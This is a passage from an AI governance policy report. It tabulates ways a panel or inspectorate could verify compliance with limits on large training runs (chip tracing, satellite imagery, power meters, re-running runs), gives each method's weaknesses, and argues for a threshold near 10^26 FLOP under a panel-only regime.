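| Panel | Trace smuggled chips through sales, shipping and payment records | Domestic chips may leave no foreign records |
| Panel | Compare declared sites with satellite images and electricity bills | Small sites look ordinary |
| Panel | Interview staff and collect cloud companies' rental records | Witnesses and companies may refuse |
| Inspectorate | Count chips and test their signatures | Covers only sites it can enter |
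| Inspectorate | Check wiring and install power meters | Meters still need trials in working data centres |
| Inspectorate | Re-run parts of declared training runs | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Nobody yet | Measure the total FLOP of a run without trusting the operator | Secure meters do not exist |
| Nobody yet | Prove that a large data centre did no undeclared training | Small accounting errors can hide a large run |
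| Nobody yet | Find every small hidden site or copied model | They may leave almost no outside evidence |

Governments that could agree only on a panel would do better to set the threshold near 10^26 FLOP than near 10^24. To exceed the higher threshold quickly, a violator would need a site that satellites could probably find, and the panel could concentrate on a manageable number of places. However, developers could legally train much more capable models, and the parties would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. They would need inspectors in place before it fell to a level that small sites could reach.
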